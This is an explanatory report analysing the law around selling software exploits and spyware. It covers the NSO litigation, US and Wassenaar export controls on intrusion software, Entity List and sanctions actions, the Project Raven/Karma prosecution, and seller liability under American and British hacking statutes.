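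NSO has appealed against the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction in December 2025, finding that NSO had not shown a strong likelihood of winning. In August 2026 NSO argued that the court should cancel an award of WhatsApp's legal fees if any other part of the judgment is overturned, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). The injunction was still in force when Hamilton ruled on contempt that October.

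### Why exploit sellers worry about the case

The Ninth Circuit's immunity ruling should worry exploit sellers because it applies to any private company selling to foreign governments and already binds federal courts in California, where Apple, Google and Meta are based. Hamilton also treated reverse engineering as part of the wrongdoing, and most exploit work starts with it. A researcher who installs an app, accepts terms that forbid reverse engineering and then builds an exploit has probably broken a contract before selling anything.

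The lawsuit itself may be a bigger deterrent than the damages. NSO's executives had to testify about prices, methods and staff, and the court penalised the company for failing to hand over Pegasus's source code. Such demands could ruin a small firm that has promised its customers secrecy.

But NSO did more than sell an exploit. It also built and maintained the system that sent messages through WhatsApp's servers. A researcher who sells a broker an exploit for the core of the iPhone's software may never touch Apple's servers, and the owner of the hacked phone would have a more obvious claim than Apple. To hold the researcher liable, a plaintiff would have to show that the researcher conspired in the later break-in or tested the exploit on the software maker's systems without permission. Sellers of exploits for messaging apps are more exposed, because a realistic test may have to pass through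 the company's servers.

Victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Attackers used Pegasus at least 226 times in 2020 and 2021 against staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed their suit against NSO on 30 September 2026 because they had not shown that the case belonged there. The journalists had argued that the attacks used infrastructure in the state, and their lawyers plan to appeal. If the ruling stands, the most likely plaintiffs will remain large American software makers, whose interest is in protecting their own products.

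A seller to an American agency could also invoke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for government work, though whether it covers contractors is untested. Hamilton found that NSO had not made an initial case that the exemption applied to any of the victims.

### What American agencies may buy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14093 in March 2023, when officials said spyware had targeted at least 50 American government staff abroad. The order forbids federal agencies from operationally using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by a foreign government or person.

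The order sets out what counts as evidence of such risks. One test is whether anyone has used the product against American officials or government computers, and another is whether a foreign government has used it to intimidate journalists, activists or political opponents. Agencies must also consider whether the supplier has responded to abuse, for example by cancelling contracts. The order names no companies, but Pegasus fails several of these tests.

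Agencies may still buy spyware to test it or develop defences. The FBI had already acquired Pegasus for testing and said it never used the spyware in an investigation. In extraordinary circumstances, the head of an agency can also waive the ban for up to a year.

The definition of commercial spyware leaves a larger gap because it covers only a complete software suite that gives remote access to a computer without its owner's consent. An agency can therefore buy a chain of exploits and add its own implant, even if the researcher who wrote the exploits also sells to NSO. The order also does not restrict purchases by state and local police.

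NSO has been trying to return to the American market. American investors bought a controlling stake in 2025, and the company appointed David Friedman, ambassador to Israel in President Trump's first term, as executive chairman. That November, NSO asked Hamilton to suspend the injunction, arguing in part that it would keep the US government from using the company's products, CyberScoop reported. The argument was weak because the executive order still barred most such use. In May 2025, officials had rebuffed NSO's attempt to get off the Entity List, and the company was still listed a year later.

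Paragon, another Israeli spyware company, has fared better. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with it in September 2024, but the government paused the work within weeks to check it against the executive order. During the pause, an American private equity firm bought Paragon, and WhatsApp accused the company of targeting about 90 of its users, including journalists. Paragon then ended its contracts with Italy, where some of the victims lived. ICE resumed the contract in August 2025. Under the order, ending the Italian contracts counted in Paragon's favour, but agencies were also supposed to take the reported attacks on journalists seriously.

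US policy on Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware, has loosened only slightly. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, along with an associate and five companies. These were the Treasury's first sanctions over the misuse of spyware. It sanctioned five more people and another company that September. The sanctions freeze any assets the targets have in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with them, including selling them exploits. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted the sanctions on three people, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa, but kept those on Dilian.

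The sanctions have not put Intellexa out of business. Charrier and colleagues call it a prolific buyer and user of zero-days and say it adapted its operations and continues to supply well-paying customers. A researcher in the United States who sold Intellexa an exploit would break the law. A foreign researcher with no American business would mainly risk being sanctioned too, unless the researcher's own country also restricted the sale.

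## Export controls on intrusion software since 2013

Countries that restrict foreign sales of hacking tools usually do so through export-control law, which requires sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how to a foreign customer. Many of these laws take their lists of controlled items from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among arms-exporting countries. The members agree the lists unanimously, but each writes them into its own law and decides which licences to grant.

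The lists cover weapons and "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. In December 2013 the 41 members, including the United States and Russia, added hacking tools to the dual-use list. France and Britain had proposed the additions amid concern about sales of surveillance systems to repressive governments, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber surveillance export control reform in the United States*. China, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all have firms in this trade but were not members. Israel nevertheless applies much of the list through its own law.

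### What counts as intrusion software

The 2013 additions depend on a new term, "intrusion software". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the American definition, which follows the Wassenaar text and has two main parts.

Intrusion software must be specially designed or modified to hide from a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat its protective measures, such as the sandbox that confines a phone app. It must also extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal course so that the program runs instructions from outside. The device can be a computer or anything else that can connect to a network, including a phone or a smart meter.

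An exploit that makes a phone's media code run an attacker's instructions meets this definition, because it has to defeat a modern phone's protective measures to do so. An implant that hides from antivirus software while it copies messages also qualifies. A file that only crashes the phone does not, which rules out many of the proofs of concept that researchers submit for bounties. The definition also excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

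The members defined intrusion software but decided not to control it directly. Slides from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Changes made to the lists 2012-2016* give two reasons: every instance is different, and taking any infected device abroad could become an export violation. For example, a business traveller might have needed a licence to fly home with a laptop that had spyware on it.

The members instead controlled what people use to make and operate intrusion software. In the American numbering, entry 4A005 covers equipment specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and 4D004 covers software designed for the same purposes. Entry 4E001.c covers "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means information such as designs and instructions.

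In a system like Pegasus, the server that sends exploits to phones would fall under 4A005, and the program that directs the implants would fall under 4D004. A researcher's notes on turning a particular flaw into a working exploit would fall under 4E001.c. None of these entries covers the finished exploit or the implant. Access Now says people have misunderstood the controls partly because the definition of "intrusion software" is separate from the entries that list what is controlled.

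### Why researchers opposed the American draft

EU countries began applying the new controls around the start of 2015. That May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) proposed an American version that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The bureau would have refused licences by default for products that supported zero-day exploits.

The bureau received almost 300 comments, which it later summarised in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries were far too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. Others objected to the burden of applying for licences for legitimate security work, or warned that the control on technology could cripple research.

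A researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's router might have needed a licence to email the company an explanation of how an attacker could exploit it, because the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. The router's owners would have remained exposed while the researcher waited for the licence. Discussing the flaw with an Indian colleague in the same office could have required a licence too, because American law treats giving controlled information to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

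The draft also threatened companies that sell tools for penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its own network and report the weaknesses. Some of these tools deliver exploits. The law firm Steptoe's *Cybersecurity community beware* notes that even some government officials thought the controls misguided or badly drawn, since the same tools can be used for both testing and attacks.

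Researchers outside the United States were already having difficulties. In 2015 HP withdrew from a Tokyo edition of Pwn2Own, the hacking contest it then ran, and the organiser of the host conference blamed the legal complications of the Wassenaar rules. The contest was meant to get flaws fixed, but it involved taking exploits across a border.

### What changed in 2017

The United States abandoned its draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 they agreed three changes.

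The most important change exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating a fix, or analysing it with them, to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging the information that such people need to deal with an attack. The researcher in Texas could now explain the router's flaw to the German company without a licence.

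The members also narrowed the entries for equipment and software. The 2013 text covered products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it, which could include an analyst's tool for studying captured malware. The new text refers to "command and control" instead and excludes products that only provide basic software updates.

The exemption depends on who receives the information and why. A bounty programme or a company's security team qualifies as a recipient, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022). Another researcher who only wants to study the technique does not, unless the exchange counts as research intended for publication. Some companies asked for a broader exemption covering the routine exchange of exploits among defenders, but the bureau refused. It said that much of what they shared, such as descriptions of attackers'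 methods, was not controlled anyway.

### The American rules of 2021 and 2022

The bureau added the revised controls to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the American rules on dual-use exports, in October 2021. They took effect on 7 March 2022, and a final version followed in May. This time the bureau received only 12 comments.

Exporters still need a licence for nearly every country by default, but a new exemption, License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), removes the requirement for most destinations. Its availability depends on the recipient, as set out in *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

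| Recipient of a controlled item | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country under the strictest American restrictions, such as Iran or North Korea | No |
| A government user from a country in Group D | No, with narrow exceptions for police and incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private user in a country listed in Group D for national security reasons or an American arms embargo, such as China | Only if the user is a bank, insurer, medical institution or American subsidiary, or for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
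| Other private users, and governments outside Group D | Yes |
| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will use the item to interfere with a computer without its owner's or operator's permission | No |

Group D consists of countries that concern the United States for at least one of five reasons: national security, nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, or an arms embargo. A country can therefore face limits on hacking tools because of its missile programme. Even Israel, a close US partner, was in Group D on three of the five grounds when the rule came out, so an American company needed a licence to sell a controlled system to the Israeli police.

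The term "government end user" is broad. In 2022 the U.S. government expanded the definition to list government research institutes and many state-owned utilities, airlines and arms suppliers. The definition already included anyone acting on a government's behalf, so a private broker buying for a ministry counts as a government end user. One company objected that it would have to check the affiliations of foreign bounty hunters before talking to them. The bureau agreed that exporters would sometimes have to do so, but kept the requirement because governments could otherwise use private individuals to obtain the tools.

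The last row of the table matters most to the exploit trade. An American company may sell a controlled system to a British bank that wants to test its own defences. If the British police want the same system to hack suspects' phones, the company needs a licence, because the phones' owners have not consented. The text makes no exception for police with a warrant. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) described ACE as so dependent on the facts that it would help only a narrow group of exporters. ACE suits penetration testers better than companies that sell to intelligence agencies, because those agencies seek unauthorised access.

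Sellers cannot avoid the restriction by not asking questions. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. A broker who tells researchers not to worry about the final customer is therefore giving them poor legal advice.

The final rule also closed a loophole in the separate licence exception for encryption items. Most hacking systems encrypt their traffic, so the EAR usually classify them as encryption items. A company could have added encryption to a hacking tool and exported it under that exception, even if it knew the customer planned to break into other people's computers. The bureau added the same restriction on knowing misuse to the encryption exception.

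The text of ACE had not changed by August 2026, but the status of one important buyer, the United Arab Emirates, had. On 10 July 2026 the bureau removed the country from Group D, where it had been listed for chemical and biological weapons and for missiles, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), concludes that Emirati government bodies can now receive controlled hacking tools under ACE. An American company thus does not need a licence to sell a ministry tools for testing the ministry's own network. It still needs one if it has reason to know that the ministry will use them against other people.

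In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the EAR more extensively in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which deals mainly with AI chips and foreign companies' use of them through overseas data centres.

### The European catch-all

The EU replaced its own export rules in September 2021 with Regulation 2021/821. According to the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), the regulation's common list of dual-use items implements the Wassenaar controls and those of other international groups. Each member state decides on its own exporters' licence applications, as Italy did for Hacking Team.

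Article 5 of the regulation also covers unlisted dual-use items that are specially designed to watch people covertly by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunications systems. An exporter needs a licence if the national authority warns that the product may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, the exporter must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who only suspect misuse.

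Whether this catch-all applies depends on what the customer will do with the product, whatever country the customer is in. An unlisted tool for spying on journalists could therefore need a licence even if the buyer is a friendly government. Finding out what the customer plans is difficult. In guidelines published in 2024, the Commission interpreted awareness as positive knowledge of the intended misuse, but it also told exporters not to remain passive. A seller that deals only with a broker may know too little about the customer's plans to have much to report.

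It is debatable whether Article 5 covers an exploit on its own. An exploit chain for taking over a phone makes covert surveillance possible, and almost nobody buys one for anything else, but the exploit itself may not collect any data, because the implant does that. An exploit for gaining higher privileges in Windows is even harder to classify, because the buyer could use it for sabotage as easily as for spying.

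Recent updates to the list have focused on other technologies. The Commission announced the latest in September 2026, subject to a two-month review by the Council and Parliament. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) mentions chipmaking equipment and advanced computing among the additions, but no hacking tools.

Britain left the EU before the 2021 regulation took effect and still uses a version of the 2009 one, which lacks the 2021 regulation's Article 5. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) said that changes to the British lists should take effect in early December 2026. The changes it describes also mainly concern chips, computing and materials.

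### Four sales under these rules

Suppose an American researcher sells an unpublished Chrome exploit to a broker in London. FAQs from the US Bureau of Industry and Security state that a finished exploit is not a controlled cybersecurity item. It falls into a residual category called EAR99, which most exporters can send to most countries without a licence. The law firm Akin Gump's *New controls on cybersecurity items* also lists intrusion software as not controlled. On this reading, the researcher can send the exploit to London without a licence.

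The broker will probably also want documentation explaining how the exploit works, and the researcher would probably need a licence to supply it. The explanation may be technology for developing intrusion software. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure doesn't apply, because the broker isn't responsible for fixing Chrome. ACE normally covers private buyers in Britain, but not if the researcher has reason to know that a customer will use the item to break into computers. A defence lawyer could argue that the customer attacks people with the exploit, not the document. The FAQs do not address this argument.

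Even whether the file is controlled can be uncertain. The FAQs treat jailbreaking software, which removes restrictions from a phone, as controlled if it includes a commercial tool specially designed to deliver exploits. Yet they also treat a program as intrusion software if it meets the definition and delivers other intrusion software, as the first exploit in a chain often does. A researcher selling a full chain could plausibly find support in the FAQs for treating it as controlled or as uncontrolled.

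Other rules may require a licence for a bare exploit. Exploits for military use may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the stricter American rules on arms exports. A separate part of the EAR requires a licence to send almost anything to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Chinese law forbids researchers in China from giving an unpublished flaw to a foreign broker at all.

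An American company needs a licence to sell the police in a Group D country an exploit with a server that delivers it to phones. The server and its software are controlled, the police are a government end user, and the company knows that they will break into phones without permission. A company in the EU would also need a licence, because the system is on the EU's common control list. The licence requirement is clear when the customer installs the system in its own country.

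The controls apply less clearly when a company keeps the system and sells only its use. The FAQs say that running penetration-testing software from a server in the United States is not an export, and that the EAR do not control services. On that reasoning, a company could hack phones from Virginia for a foreign police force without exporting a cybersecurity item. It could still be breaking American hacking law, and the ITAR may restrict the service. This gap affects a common business model, since spyware companies already run part of their systems for customers.

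**A report to a foreign software maker.** According to the FAQs, a researcher may privately send a foreign company an exploit for its product without permission from the bureau. The exploit is not controlled, and the exemption for vulnerability disclosure covers the explanation sent with it.

A researcher who reports a flaw to the company responsible for fixing it, so that it can be fixed, doesn't need a licence under the American cyber rules, even if the company is Chinese and must pass the report to its government within two days. American law therefore allows a report that may give Chinese intelligence early access to a flaw, but requires a licence to send a detailed explanation to a British broker. The law treats the two differently because, without reports to the company, anyone who found the flaw could still exploit it.

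The exemption covers only information, so a researcher who also sends controlled delivery software to a state-owned Chinese telecoms company would need a licence. It also does not override restrictions on particular recipients, such as those on the Entity List.

A researcher who posts an exploit and a full explanation online for anyone to read needs no export licence. The EAR does not cover published software and technology, even if an intelligence agency downloads them. The European and Wassenaar lists contain similar exceptions for software and technology in the public domain.

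Publication protects research from export controls, but exploit sellers cannot use it to make a sale because it gives the information to the software maker as well as the buyer. The rules are less certain before publication, when a researcher may want to send a draft to foreign colleagues who have no role in fixing the flaw. According to the FAQs, work intended for publication "may qualify" as fundamental research, which the EAR do not cover. A researcher who shares a technique privately and then sells it would have trouble using that defence.

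### The Entity List additions of November 2021

Exporters need a licence to send items covered by the EAR to foreign parties on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses it. On 3 November 2021, two weeks after publishing the interim cyber rule, the Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru to the list. It also added COSEINC in Singapore and Positive Technologies in Russia, accusing both of dealing in tools used to break into computer systems. It did not publish details of the tools or their buyers.

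The listing of COSEINC is the most relevant to the exploit trade, because COSEINC was a small firm that sold exploits, while NSO and Candiru sold complete systems. It also fills part of the gap in the cyber rules. An American researcher can usually send a foreign broker a bare exploit without a licence, but not if the broker is on the Entity List, because that restriction also covers EAR99 items. The government therefore doesn't have to decide whether an exploit sent to a listed buyer is a delivery tool.

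The list restricts only what people send to COSEINC. It does not forbid American companies to buy from the firm or stop a Singaporean researcher from selling it an exploit developed without American technology. The owners of a small broker can also set up a new company under another name, although officials can add that one to the list too. Starting again is easier for a firm whose main assets are a few researchers and their contacts than for a chip manufacturer.

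Positive Technologies is a much larger company that sells security products and has found many flaws in Western software. The US Treasury sanctioned it in April 2021, accusing it of supporting Russian intelligence and hosting conferences that the security services used for recruitment. The company denied wrongdoing. Those sanctions already barred Americans from doing business with it, so being put on the Entity List mainly added restrictions on foreigners passing American goods and software to it.

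The listing also complicated defensive work. An American company can read a flaw report from a researcher at Positive Technologies, but its engineers might need a licence to reply with unpublished technical details. The exemption for vulnerability disclosure would remove those details from the cyber controls, but not from the restrictions on a listed company.

In July 2023 the US Commerce Department added four companies in the Intellexa and Cytrox groups, which make the Predator spyware, to its Entity List, citing trafficking in exploits.

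### Have the controls reduced the trade?

There is little sign that export controls have reduced the supply of exploits. Brokers' advertised prices have risen since the controls began, and spyware companies and their customers were still using many zero-days in 2025. Reduced supply could also have raised prices, but better phone security is a more likely cause.

None of this shows how large the trade would have been without controls. Even the bureau had no export data for the new entries when it finalised its rule in 2022, so it estimated the number of shipments from broader figures on telecoms and computing. It put the yearly cost of compliance at $2,520. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better figure.

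The controls do not cover most finished exploits, and the EAR generally do not apply to a foreign researcher who sells an exploit made without American technology. A company can also move to a country with weaker rules. Tightening the Wassenaar text would require the agreement of every member, including Russia.

A licence can even help a spyware company. Italy's blanket authorisation let Hacking Team answer critics by pointing to official approval. Licensing changes the trade only if officials refuse applications. Israel reportedly became stricter about which buyers were eligible after the United States added NSO to its Entity List. This is the best evidence that American pressure reduced some sales, though that pressure came from the Entity List and diplomacy rather than from the rules on intrusion software.

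The effect of being put on the list has depended on how much a company needed Western business. NSO has spent years trying to get off the list. Positive Technologies floated its shares in Moscow a month after being added, and grew quickly when Western competitors left Russia in 2022.

Criminal enforcement of export controls can do serious damage to a spyware company. German authorities investigated FinFisher, a Munich spyware company, for exporting its product without a licence, and raided its offices in 2020. The company filed for insolvency in early 2022. In 2023 prosecutors charged four former managers over a sale to Turkish intelligence worth about €5 million. They alleged that the company had disguised the deal by naming a Bulgarian firm as the seller and the customs authority in Ankara as the customer.

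## The American exploit sold to the United Arab Emirates

American prosecutors, like the German ones who pursued FinFisher, have used export law against people who supplied a government with a hacking system. In 2021 they charged three former members of the US armed forces who had built and run Karma, a tool for breaking into iPhones, for the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Karma relied on exploits that two American companies had sold for a total of more than $2 million, but prosecutors did not charge either company.

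### From CyberPoint to DarkMatter

Around 2009 the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Maryland contractor, to help it build an equivalent of the NSA. CyberPoint recruited more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives for a team that became known as Project Raven. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021), an analysis by two former Justice Department lawyers, summarises what team members told Reuters. Recruits were first told they would defend Emirati networks, then learned in a second briefing that the real job was hacking. The team first targeted the Islamic State, and later foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists.

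Accounts differ on what CyberPoint's State Department licence covered. In *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Immergut (2025), a federal judge in Oregon, repeated one victim's allegation that it covered only defensive work. Reuters reported that it also allowed CyberPoint to collect information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE, but not to target Americans. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the three men also treats hacking as part of the licensed work. The agreement is better evidence than the opinion because the men accepted its facts under oath, while the judge only assumed the allegations were true.

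In late 2015 the UAE began moving the work to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. DarkMatter had too few skilled hackers, so it offered CyberPoint's managers more money. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke accepted and kept working in the same building with the same equipment. CyberPoint's staff and lawyers had warned them, in writing and in person, that they would need their own licence at DarkMatter because CyberPoint's would not cover them, but none of them applied for one.

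### How Karma worked

Baier bought the first exploit from an American company in May 2016 for about $750,000. It was a zero-click attack on the iPhone through iMessage, Apple's messaging app. Citizen Lab's *The Great iPwn* (2020) notes that Apple had not confined some parts of iMessage as tightly as other apps, which may have helped attackers.

The exploit was not yet much use for spying because it gave access to the phone but collected nothing from it, and it set off notifications that the owner could see. Apple or the victim might also have traced the attack to its sender. DarkMatter's team modified the exploit, added malware to collect data, and used anonymous servers to hide the source of the attacks. Karma could then copy emails, text messages, passwords and login tokens, which keep a user signed in to an online account. The team used stolen tokens to get into victims' accounts.

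An Apple update made Karma less effective in September 2016. The next month Baier paid a second American company more than $1.3 million for a better exploit, other hacking tools and maintenance. The new version of Karma succeeded in 90% to 95% of attempts until August 2017, when Apple updated its software again. The UAE got about four months of full use from the first purchase, at roughly $190,000 a month, and about ten months from the second, at roughly $130,000 a month. Both versions kept working against phones whose owners had not installed the updates.

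Reuters reported that the UAE used Karma against hundreds of people, including the Emir of Qatar and the Yemeni Nobel peace laureate Tawakkol Karman, according to AppleInsider's *Former US spies used iPhone hack tool on dissidents*. "It was like Christmas," said Lori Stroud, a former NSA operative on the team, whom Cult of Mac quotes from the same investigation.

Another reported target was Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi campaigner for women's right to drive, whom the team code-named Purple Sword. She says Emirati police arrested her in March 2018 and sent her to Saudi Arabia, where interrogators tortured her and mentioned details of her private messages.

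The court papers do not name the companies that sold the exploits. In September 2021 MIT Technology Review, citing two sources, identified one of them as Accuvant, a Denver firm that specialised in iPhone exploits. The article, which Communications Today reprinted as *This US company sold iPhone hacking tools to UAE spies*, gives a price of more than $1.3 million, which matches the second purchase. By the time the article appeared, Accuvant had become part of a larger company, Optiv, which said that it had cooperated fully with the Justice Department and was not a subject of the investigation. A fuller copy of the article in The Technology Express adds that Accuvant sold the same exploit to several other customers at the same time.

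### The agreement of September 2021

Prosecutors charged each man with two counts of conspiracy. According to Van Grack and Folio, one of the counts was the first in which American prosecutors treated hacking as a breach of the ITAR, the US rules on arms exports.

The ITAR control "defence services" as well as weapons. Defence services include helping a foreigner design, develop, maintain or use an item on the US Munitions List, and Americans need a State Department licence to provide them, even while living abroad. The list covers electronic systems specially designed for intelligence purposes that collect or exploit information from the electromagnetic spectrum. Phones communicate by radio, so the State Department concluded in August 2019 that the list covered Karma. Americans who helped DarkMatter build and run Karma were therefore providing defence services without a licence.

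In the second charge, prosecutors accused the men of conspiring to commit computer fraud, by breaking into phones and accounts, and "access device fraud", by misusing stolen passwords and tokens.

The men avoided trial through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charges if the men kept to certain conditions for three years. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000. According to the agreed facts, each man had earned at least that much from the work after American income tax. The agreement therefore took away their gains but did not clearly cost them anything more.

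The men also had to leave any jobs with Emirati security agencies within 60 days, cooperate with the FBI and disclose their finances every year. They gave up their American security clearances and promised never to seek new ones, or to work again for the UAE's security agencies or their hacking contractors. They could not take jobs that involved providing defence services, and needed approval before taking work that involved hacking techniques.

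In June 2022 they settled separate civil charges with the State Department, without admitting or denying them, and accepted a ban of at least three years on all ITAR-controlled trade. The department's *Proposed Charging Letter* to each man says the department would have refused a licence for some of the work if he had applied. The charge against Gericke covers only the period up to February 2017, when he ceased to be an American citizen. He kept working in DarkMatter's hacking operations until about November 2018, but the rule on defence services depends on who provides them, so a foreigner can often do the same job abroad without an American licence.

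Van Grack and Folio call the deal extraordinarily forgiving for people who had been warned so clearly. They think prosecutors worried about proving that the men knew they were breaking the law, as a criminal ITAR charge requires. If CyberPoint had already been hacking people its licence did not cover, the men could have said they believed their work at DarkMatter was just as lawful. Prosecutors would also have had to explain why they had charged only three of the many people who did similar work. Because the men settled, no judge ruled on whether a system like Karma belongs on the Munitions List.

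### Why prosecutors did not charge the sellers

The agreement gives no reason for leaving out the two companies, but its facts suggest several.

Two paragraphs of the agreement describe what the exploits could not do when they arrived. An exploit that collects no information is hard to describe as a system specially designed for intelligence purposes, and the State Department's opinion was about the finished Karma system. If the exploits were not on the Munitions List, the companies did not need an ITAR licence to export them. The Commerce Department's rules on intrusion software did not take effect until 2022, and even they exclude most finished exploits.

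The hacking charge would have required proof of what the companies knew. Baier and Adams dealt directly with both companies, but it is not clear from the agreed facts whether either company knew whom the UAE would target. The three men, by contrast, had supervised thousands of operations and ignored legal advice. Optiv's cooperation may also have counted in its favour.

A seller who helps the customer after delivery is in a weaker legal position. Alhathloul alleges that the men discussed with both companies how to build the exploits into a hacking system, and the second purchase included maintenance. Prosecutors could argue that someone who knowingly helps a foreign agency build or repair such a system is providing a defence service, even if the original exploit needed no licence. No court has ruled on that argument, but maintenance is a normal part of an exploit sale, so many sellers would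 risk prosecution if it succeeded.

The agreement protects only the three defendants, but it is probably too late to charge anyone over the 2016 sales because prosecutions must begin within five years for most federal crimes.

### Selling one's own exploit: American law

Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker, was guilty of stealing trade secrets. A researcher who sells a flaw they found themselves has not stolen anything, and sanctions matter only if the buyer is sanctioned. The researcher's main criminal risk is being held responsible for the customer's hacking.

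The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers or damage them. It forbids trafficking in passwords but does not generally ban making or selling hacking tools. A separate wiretapping law forbids selling devices designed mainly to intercept communications secretly. To convict the seller of an exploit under the Act, prosecutors have to connect the sale to a break-in. They can charge conspiracy if the seller agreed with others to commit the crime, or aiding and abetting if the seller helped with the crime and intended it to succeed.

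Courts have long accepted both charges against people who supply criminals. In 2018 a jury in Virginia convicted Ruslans Bondars, who ran a service that let hackers check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years in prison. Taylor Huddleston, who used a hackers' forum to sell a program for secretly controlling other people's computers, pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received 33 months. Prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into the victims' computers himself.

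It is harder to say how much a seller has to know to be liable for a buyer's crime. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy merely by knowing about the illegal distilling. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a company that had sold a doctor far more morphine than any honest practice could use. Morphine was a restricted drug, and the company had encouraged the large orders. In 2025 the court threw out Mexico's lawsuit against American gun makers, partly because merchants do not become accomplices merely by knowing that some customers will misuse their products.

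An exploit is more like morphine than sugar, because it has few uses apart from getting into computers. But a researcher who sells one to a broker and is told only that the customer is "a Western government" has probably not agreed to any particular crime. If the researcher deliberately avoids finding out more, a jury may treat that as knowledge. The case against a seller is much stronger if they know that the customer hacks journalists, adapt the exploit for that customer and repair it after each software update.

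Sales to American agencies are the safest because the Act exempts the agencies' authorised work. If an agency's hacking is lawful, the seller has not helped anyone commit a crime. This reasoning is strong, though untested for contractors.

The exception does not mention foreign agencies. An Emirati official with every permission that Emirati law requires may still break the American statute. A State Department licence would not obviously help either, because the Act contains no exception for licensed exporters. In practice, the licence seems to have mattered a great deal, because prosecutors based their charges only on the men's work for DarkMatter.

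For a foreign hack to be a crime under the Act, the victim's device must also have some connection with the United States. Alhathloul's lawsuit against DarkMatter and the three men is the best guide to how strong that connection must be. Immergut ruled in August 2025 that the Act applies to conduct abroad, and wrote that every court to consider the question had reached the same conclusion. She agreed with the defendants that an internet connection in Saudi Arabia or the UAE is not enough by itself. But she found the connection sufficient for the case to continue, because Alhathloul said she had used her iPhone to contact people in the United States and that the defendants had taken data from it while she was visiting the country.

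The judge also rejected the argument that an American court could not consider a conspiracy with Emirati officials. Alhathloul was asking her to decide whether private defendants had broken American law, and she could do that without declaring any act of the UAE invalid. She dismissed a separate claim that the three men had taken part in a crime against humanity.

In their *Defendants' Joint Motion for Certification of Interlocutory Appeal* (2025), DarkMatter Group and the other defendants asked for permission to appeal early. DarkMatter Group filed its answer to the complaint that October. The ruling is an early decision in a civil case, so other judges do not have to follow it. Alhathloul also has not sued the companies that sold the exploits. The ruling still gives prosecutors a way to argue that a foreign government's hacking can be a crime that an American seller helped to commit. It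 also makes American exploits riskier for foreign buyers, because Immergut counted the purchases among the reasons DarkMatter had to answer to an American court.

### Britain and Germany

Prosecutors in Britain do not need to prove that anyone used the exploit. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which Parliament added in 2006, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending that someone will use it for a hacking offence, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to do so. An article can be a program or data, which would include an exploit and probably its documentation. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

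The second offence makes section 3A stricter than American law. A seller who believes the customer will probably hack people illegally can be guilty without wanting it to happen. Security researchers objected that the same tools have legitimate uses. In guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Selling to a vetted list of professionals is therefore safer than posting an offer on an open forum.

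Courts have convicted people under section 3A for selling tools to criminals. In 2018, for example, Goncalo Esteves received two years in prison after admitting that he sold services for hiding malware from antivirus programs. Selling to the British police or GCHQ is different, because a valid warrant makes their hacking lawful. The section does not clearly address sales to foreign governments. The main hacking offences normally require a link with Britain, such as a hacker or a computer in the country. Emirati officials in Abu Dhabi who hack a phone in Riyadh may therefore commit no British offence, and a London seller could argue that the exploit was not intended for use in an offence.

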